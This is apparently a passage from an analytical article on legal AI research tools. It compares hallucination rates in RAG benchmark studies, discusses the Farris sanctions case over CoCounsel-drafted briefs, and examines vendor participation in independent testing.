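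LexisNexis says it already does some of this. Jeff Pfeifer told LawSites that Lexis+ AI also tries to work out what the user wants, ranks sources, and checks citations with Shepard's, the company's service for tracking how later courts have treated a case. He credits these additions for the product's better results, but the study can neither confirm nor rule out that explanation. The *Casey* answer, in which *Reynolds* appeared with a positive Shepard's symbol, shows that citation checking does not catch an overruled rule described inside the cited case.

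### Changing one part at a time

Researchers can get around closed products by building a system themselves and swapping its parts. For *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) built eight systems by combining two search methods with four language models. One search method, BM25, matches keywords, and the other, E5, compares meanings. They tested the systems on 317 questions about the EU's data protection law, in English, and Luxembourg's civil code, in French.

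The questions and the measure come from an earlier paper, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli's *Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law* (2026). Software splits each answer into claims and checks them against a reference answer and the retrieved passages. A claim counts as hallucinated if neither supports it. The table gives the percentage of answers with at least one hallucinated claim.

| Model | Data protection, BM25 | Data protection, E5 | Civil code, BM25 | Civil code, E5 |
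|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.5 | 48.3 | 45.8 | 32.1 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 20.1 | 21.5 | 41.1 | 13.7 |
| GPT-4 | 30.9 | 20.1 | 15.5 | 9.5 |
| GPT-5 | 20.1 | 36.2 | 8.3 | 22.0 |

On the data protection questions, switching from BM25 to E5 raised GPT-5's hallucination rate from 20.1% to 36.2%, even though its answers became shorter. The same switch lowered GPT-4's rate from 30.9% to 20.1%. Neither search method was better for every model, which supports Magesh and colleagues' view that one often cannot attribute a hallucination to a single component.

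The kind of error also changed when GPT-5 used E5 instead of BM25. The share of its data protection answers with an outright contradicted claim fell from 10.7% to 5.3%. I would be careful with these figures because, for some systems, the reported rate of contradicted answers is higher than the rate of hallucinated answers, which should be impossible if contradictions are a type of hallucination. Das and colleagues had also found that automated checking is poor at detecting contradictions in legal text.

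Das and colleagues conclude that better retrieval alone is unlikely to solve the problem. Butler and Butler (2026), in *Legal RAG Bench*, give retrieval a much larger role, arguing that many apparent hallucinations begin with a failed search. They tested three search models with two language models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, on 100 questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria. Average correctness ranged from 74% to 94% depending on the search model, but only from 81% to 82% depending on the language model.

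Butler and Butler work for Isaacus, which makes the winning search model. Their design also favours their conclusion. They wrote each question so that, as far as possible, a single passage would answer it, and they avoided the passage's wording. Finding that passage is then most of the task, but Magesh and colleagues' main point about legal research is that often no such passage exists. Both language models were also among the strongest available, so there was little room for one to beat the other.

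Still, with the best search model, both language models answered at least 93% of the questions correctly. Misreading was the main problem with Westlaw's tool in 2024, and newer models may do much less of it when they get the right passage. But the passages came from a single legal guide, so the test provides little evidence about whether a model can tell a court's holding from a losing argument.

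### Have false premises become a bigger problem?

At first sight, the 2026 results on false premises look worse than those of 2024. Das and colleagues had only 13 false-premise questions in their main test, but they also ran six of the systems on 142 questions written by an outside legal expert, more than 50 of which had false premises. The systems hallucinated on between 6.5% and 55% of these, depending on the system and the body of law. GPT-5's range was 23% to 39%. In 2024, Lexis+ AI hallucinated on 18% of its false-premise queries, Westlaw's tool on 23% and GPT-4 on 9%.

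These rates measure different things. If a model correctly rejects the premise and then adds a true fact found in neither the reference answer nor the retrieved passages, Das and colleagues' software counts a hallucination. Magesh and colleagues' graders would not count one merely because support was missing. When a model faithfully repeats a passage that does not apply, Magesh and colleagues count that as a hallucination, but Das and colleagues put it in a separate category. For example, if the search had returned an old passage stating the *Casey* test, an answer repeating it would not have added to Das and colleagues' hallucination rate.

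When GPT-4 used BM25 on the data protection questions, Das and colleagues classed 2.9% of its claims as hallucinated. Another 43% fell into the separate category of claims that were missing from the reference answer but supported by a retrieved passage. Many of these were probably harmless extra detail, but any claims that misapplied the law would be in this category too.

The questions also differed in difficulty. Ten of the 22 in the 2024 study were absurd, such as a request for a case holding that a pedestrian can commit theft by absorbing sunlight meant for solar panels. Das and colleagues give a much more plausible example, which asks how EU law requires companies to submit their data protection assessments to a public registry, although it has no such requirement. The closest equivalents in the 2024 study are the ten questions that reversed an actual court holding. Lexis+ AI hallucinated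 on two of those and Westlaw's tool on three, which is well within the 2026 range.

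## Who should test legal AI tools, and what has later testing found?

Lawyers cannot repair a tool's search engine or language model, but they are responsible for whatever they file. Magesh and colleagues base their case for public testing on that responsibility. Most American states have adopted some version of the American Bar Association's model rules of conduct. Rule 1.1 requires competence, including "thoroughness and preparation". Rule 5.3 requires lawyers to make reasonable efforts to ensure that helpers who are not lawyers meet the profession's standards, and the authors also apply it to software. An AI task force of New York's bar association says that lawyers have a duty to understand the benefits and risks of the tools they use.

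To understand a tool's risks, people need to know how often it makes mistakes and on what. General reading about AI does not help much, since error rates vary widely between tools. In 2024, neither Thomson Reuters nor LexisNexis published an error rate, and outsiders could not easily measure one. Thomson Reuters had at first refused to give Magesh and colleagues access to Westlaw's tool, and LexisNexis's terms of service forbid automated queries.

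According to Magesh and colleagues, this means lawyers must either check every statement and citation themselves, losing the time the tool was supposed to save, or trust the tool blindly and neglect their duties.

Having to check every answer reduces the time that legal AI tools save, but checking an answer can still take less time than finding it from scratch. Magesh and colleagues think the tools can be valuable as a first step in research. Lawyers would still need to check answers if a tool's error rate were published, because knowing that it was wrong 5% of the time wouldn't tell them whether a particular answer was wrong. The rate would mainly help them choose between tools and decide whether a tool is worth using once they count the time spent checking.

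### *United States v. Farris*

Courts expect lawyers to check everything, whichever tool they use. In *Farris*, the April 2026 case about briefs drafted with Westlaw's CoCounsel, the Sixth Circuit judges first became suspicious because the main brief's file was named "CoCounsel Skill Results". They then found three quotations that were not in the cited sources or, as far as they could discover, in any other relevant authority.

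The briefs also misstated two earlier decisions. Farris was appealing a sentencing increase for playing a leading role in drug trafficking. His lawyer's main brief cited *United States v. Washington* as reversing such an increase, when the court had upheld it. The brief also claimed that the court in *United States v. Anthony* threw out an increase for lack of evidence that the defendant had supervised anyone, but that defendant had admitted to supervising others, and the court had ruled on a narrow question of counting that was irrelevant to Farris. Westlaw's earlier tool made the same kind of mistake in 2024, when it reported the opposite of what courts had decided.

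The judges blamed the lawyer, who admitted that he had not properly verified the draft. Citing Rule 5.3, they also held that he did not meet his obligations by leaving "staff" to supervise the AI's work. They wrote that lawyers should know how a technology can lead to inaccuracies, even when it comes from a trusted legal company, and cited Magesh and colleagues. They removed the lawyer from the appeal and sent the opinion to the circuit's chief judge to consider disciplinary proceedings.

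*Farris* is a single case, so it cannot provide an error rate. Nobody outside Thomson Reuters knows how many briefs lawyers have drafted with CoCounsel, and nobody knows how many of those briefs contain errors that no judge noticed. The case is also weak evidence about RAG in particular, because the opinion does not establish whether CoCounsel searched Westlaw before writing the draft.

A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) said that the Westlaw and Lexis assistants often cite cases that do not support the point they are cited for. The defender gave the example of a question about whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity. Interviews can't show how often this happens either, because people tend to remember the bad answers.

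### Who should run the tests?

Magesh and colleagues do not think companies can be left to test their own tools. They write that vendor-driven audits of face recognition and hiring software failed to identify serious problems with accuracy and fairness.

Law firms have not made up for the lack of systematic testing. Paul Weiss, a firm with more than $2 billion in annual revenue, spent nearly a year and a half testing a legal AI product. Stanford HAI reported that the firm did not develop "hard metrics" because checking the output took so much work. Smaller firms can't afford even this much testing. Magesh and colleagues argue that if only rich firms can evaluate the tools, we should be sceptical of claims that AI will improve poorer people's access to justice.

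Magesh and colleagues want professional organisations and outsiders with no stake in the results to run public tests of legal AI tools. Their model is the face recognition testing programme of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency. Developers give NIST their software, and NIST runs it on images it keeps private, so nobody can tune a product to the test. Magesh and colleagues withheld half of their own dataset for a similar reason, but the companies had already received those questions during the test. A legal version of the NIST programme would need either new questions for every round or an agreement by the companies not to look at the questions.

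Magesh and colleagues also ask companies to disclose what kinds of questions their customers ask the tools. That information would help settle the dispute over whether the 202 questions were too hard.

Companies also have a legal reason to want reliable numbers. Competitors can sue over false advertising under the federal Lanham Act. The Securities and Exchange Commission has charged investment advisers with making misleading claims about AI, and the Federal Trade Commission has warned companies against AI claims that lack scientific support. These examples do not involve legal research companies, so the risk to LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters is somewhat speculative.

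Thomson Reuters told Artificial Lawyer, in a statement printed in *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle*, that researchers should use its products only for their intended purpose and establish benchmarks and definitions "in partnership with those working in the industry". The first request is fair, but the second is riskier because the companies' definitions were part of the dispute. Testers can ask a company how to use its product without letting it help decide what counts as an error.

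LexisNexis cited independent testing when the results suited it. Its post *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* (2024) is dated 1 June, two days after the revised study added Westlaw's tool, but the headline still compares Lexis+ AI only with Ask Practical Law AI. In the post, LexisNexis also reuses a sentence that Magesh and colleagues quote from Wellen, changing "100% hallucination-free" to "100% authority-backed", though it still promises elsewhere in the post that all linked citations are hallucination-free.

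### The vendors who stayed away

LLRX urged caution about the 2024 figures in light of two newer products, LexisNexis's Protégé, released in January 2025, and the version of CoCounsel released that August. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a survey of the research, found that evaluations of legal AI appear slowly while the field changes quickly, and that each covers only particular tools doing particular tasks at one point in time. Das and colleagues showed in 2026 that RAG systems built by researchers still hallucinate, but they did not test commercial products.

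Vals AI, an American company that evaluates AI systems, has come closest to the public benchmark that Magesh and colleagues wanted. Its first legal report, in February 2025, covered seven tasks, such as summarising documents. CoCounsel averaged 79.5% on the four tasks it was entered for and scored higher than a group of lawyers on three of them, according to Vals AI's *CoCounsel* (2025). Vals AI postponed legal research to a separate report. LexisNexis withdrew Lexis+ AI from every task except legal research, as Law360 reported in *Harvey Leads In Benchmarking Study Against Human Lawyers*.

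Lexis+ AI was also missing from the legal research report, which came out in October 2025. Spokespeople for LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters said neither company had opted in, and gave no reason, according to LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). A third large company, vLex, agreed to enter its assistant, Vincent AI, but withdrew before publication. It said the test was not designed for enterprise tools.

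Vals AI's *VLAIR* tested only ChatGPT and the products of three smaller companies, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage. Law firms, including Paul Weiss, supplied 200 questions typical of private practice. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who or what had written them. The four products scored between 78% and 81% for accuracy. LawSites reported that lawyers working without generative AI scored 71%, though their shorter answers may have lowered their score.

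ChatGPT with web search matched the legal products' average accuracy of 80%, but scored 70% on the quality of its sources, compared with their 76%. So a specialised legal database seems to have improved the citations more than the answers.

Graders could give partial credit, so an accuracy score of 80% does not mean that 20% of answers contained hallucinations. The questions also specified which jurisdiction to search, which made finding an applicable authority easier than it is in real research.

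Vals AI is not a perfectly neutral tester, since at least one participant is also its customer. The bigger problem is that it tests products only with the vendor's consent and lets vendors withdraw before publication. Companies that expect or receive a bad score can therefore stay out of the published results, which probably make legal AI look better than it is. NIST's approach would not solve this unless buyers or regulators gave companies a reason to take part.

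### Does checking use up the time saved?

*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that measured how people work with these tools, rather than how the tools perform alone. The researchers gave 127 law students six tasks, such as writing a legal memo or analysing a complaint (Michigan Law, 2025). Each student did two tasks without AI, two with Vincent AI, which uses RAG, and two with o1-preview, an OpenAI model that works through a problem before answering.

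Both tools improved the quality of the work and raised productivity in five of the six tasks, with significant gains of 50% to 130%. Schwarcz and colleagues report that Vincent AI did not increase hallucinations. vLex made a stronger claim in *Ready for Primetime* (2025), where it advertised "even fewer than humans".

This trial is the best evidence that lawyers are not limited to the two bad options Magesh and colleagues describe, because the students still came out well ahead. But the students did not risk sanctions, so they may have checked less carefully than a lawyer who has to sign a brief. The trial also doesn't show how the Westlaw or Lexis products would have performed.

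### Fifty-state surveys

In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) independently tested newer Westlaw and Lexis features that produce fifty-state surveys, which compare the law on a question across all the states. This is a narrower task than general legal research. LexisNexis advertised that its AI could do in minutes what had taken weeks, and Westlaw promised "comprehensive reports". The researchers tested both on 1,647 yes-or-no questions about whether a given state has a particular unemployment insurance rule. They took the correct answers from tables that lawyers at the US Department of Labor spend months compiling.

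The table also includes STARA, a statutory research system that academics developed. The third column gives the share of a tool's "yes" answers that matched the key, and the last column gives the share of the laws in the key that the tool found.

| Tool | Accuracy | "Yes" answers that were right | Laws found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 50% | 91% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 69% | 29% |
| STARA | 83% | 76% | 87% |
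| STARA, after corrections to the key | 92% | 94% | 89% |

Flipping a coin would get about half of these questions right. Westlaw's tool answered "yes" far too often, including 596 times when the answer key had "no". Lexis+ AI made the opposite mistake and missed 71% of the laws. Its errors are probably harder to catch, since a lawyer can look up a law that a tool lists but has no reason to look for one it leaves out.

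The comparison is somewhat unfair to the commercial tools. The government's lawyers had overlooked some laws, and Afane and colleagues corrected the answer key only where it disagreed with STARA, so some of Westlaw's 596 apparent errors may be correct answers. Westlaw also accepted only 300 characters per query, compared with 5,000 for Lexis+ AI, so the researchers had to cut most of the background from its queries. But the government's omissions can't explain why Lexis+ AI missed so many laws, because the government had listed the ones it missed.

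The researchers also had a stake in the outcome. Some of them had helped develop STARA, and Daniel Ho co-authored both this study and the 2024 one. They are independent of LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, but they are not the disinterested testers that Magesh and colleagues asked for.

### What Thomson Reuters publishes now

On a sales page for the current CoCounsel, *AI legal research comparison for small law firms*, Thomson Reuters tells lawyers that they can "cite with confidence" using "Fiduciary-Grade AI". The law firm Steptoe explains in *The Weekly Inference* that the company defines this as AI whose every output is grounded in verified content and whose every citation leads to a source the lawyer can open. The claim about citations is close to LexisNexis's old promise about links, but the claim about outputs is much broader, and a single false statement would disprove it.

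The company also publishes some test results, which it did not do when Magesh and colleagues wrote their paper. Its benchmark, CoCoBench, consists of hundreds of tasks written by lawyers, with model answers. Tyler Alexander, who oversees CoCounsel's reliability, argues in *Why Legal AI Needs a New Standard* (2026) that bar exam questions and single prompts do not capture how lawyers work, because an early mistake can carry through research, drafting and revision. That is a good reason to test longer tasks, which the 2024 study did not include.

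In *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change* (2026), Alexander reported results for 50 tasks that would each take a lawyer about six hours. CoCounsel finished each in under eight minutes, and experienced lawyers preferred its work to the model answer on nearly 40% of them. This result is impressive, but it doesn't measure accuracy, because CoCounsel's answers on the other tasks could have been anything from as good as the model answer to badly wrong.

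According to Alexander, CoCoBench distinguishes properly supported claims from claims that cite invented authorities and claims that cite real authorities that do not support them. He calls a real but unsupportive citation potentially more dangerous than an invented case, because everything about it looks credible. Magesh and colleagues made the same point in 2024, and Dahn, also of Thomson Reuters, replied then that a wrong reference under a correct answer does little harm. The company now seems to agree with Magesh and colleagues about which errors matter, but Alexander does not report in his announcement how often CoCounsel makes them.
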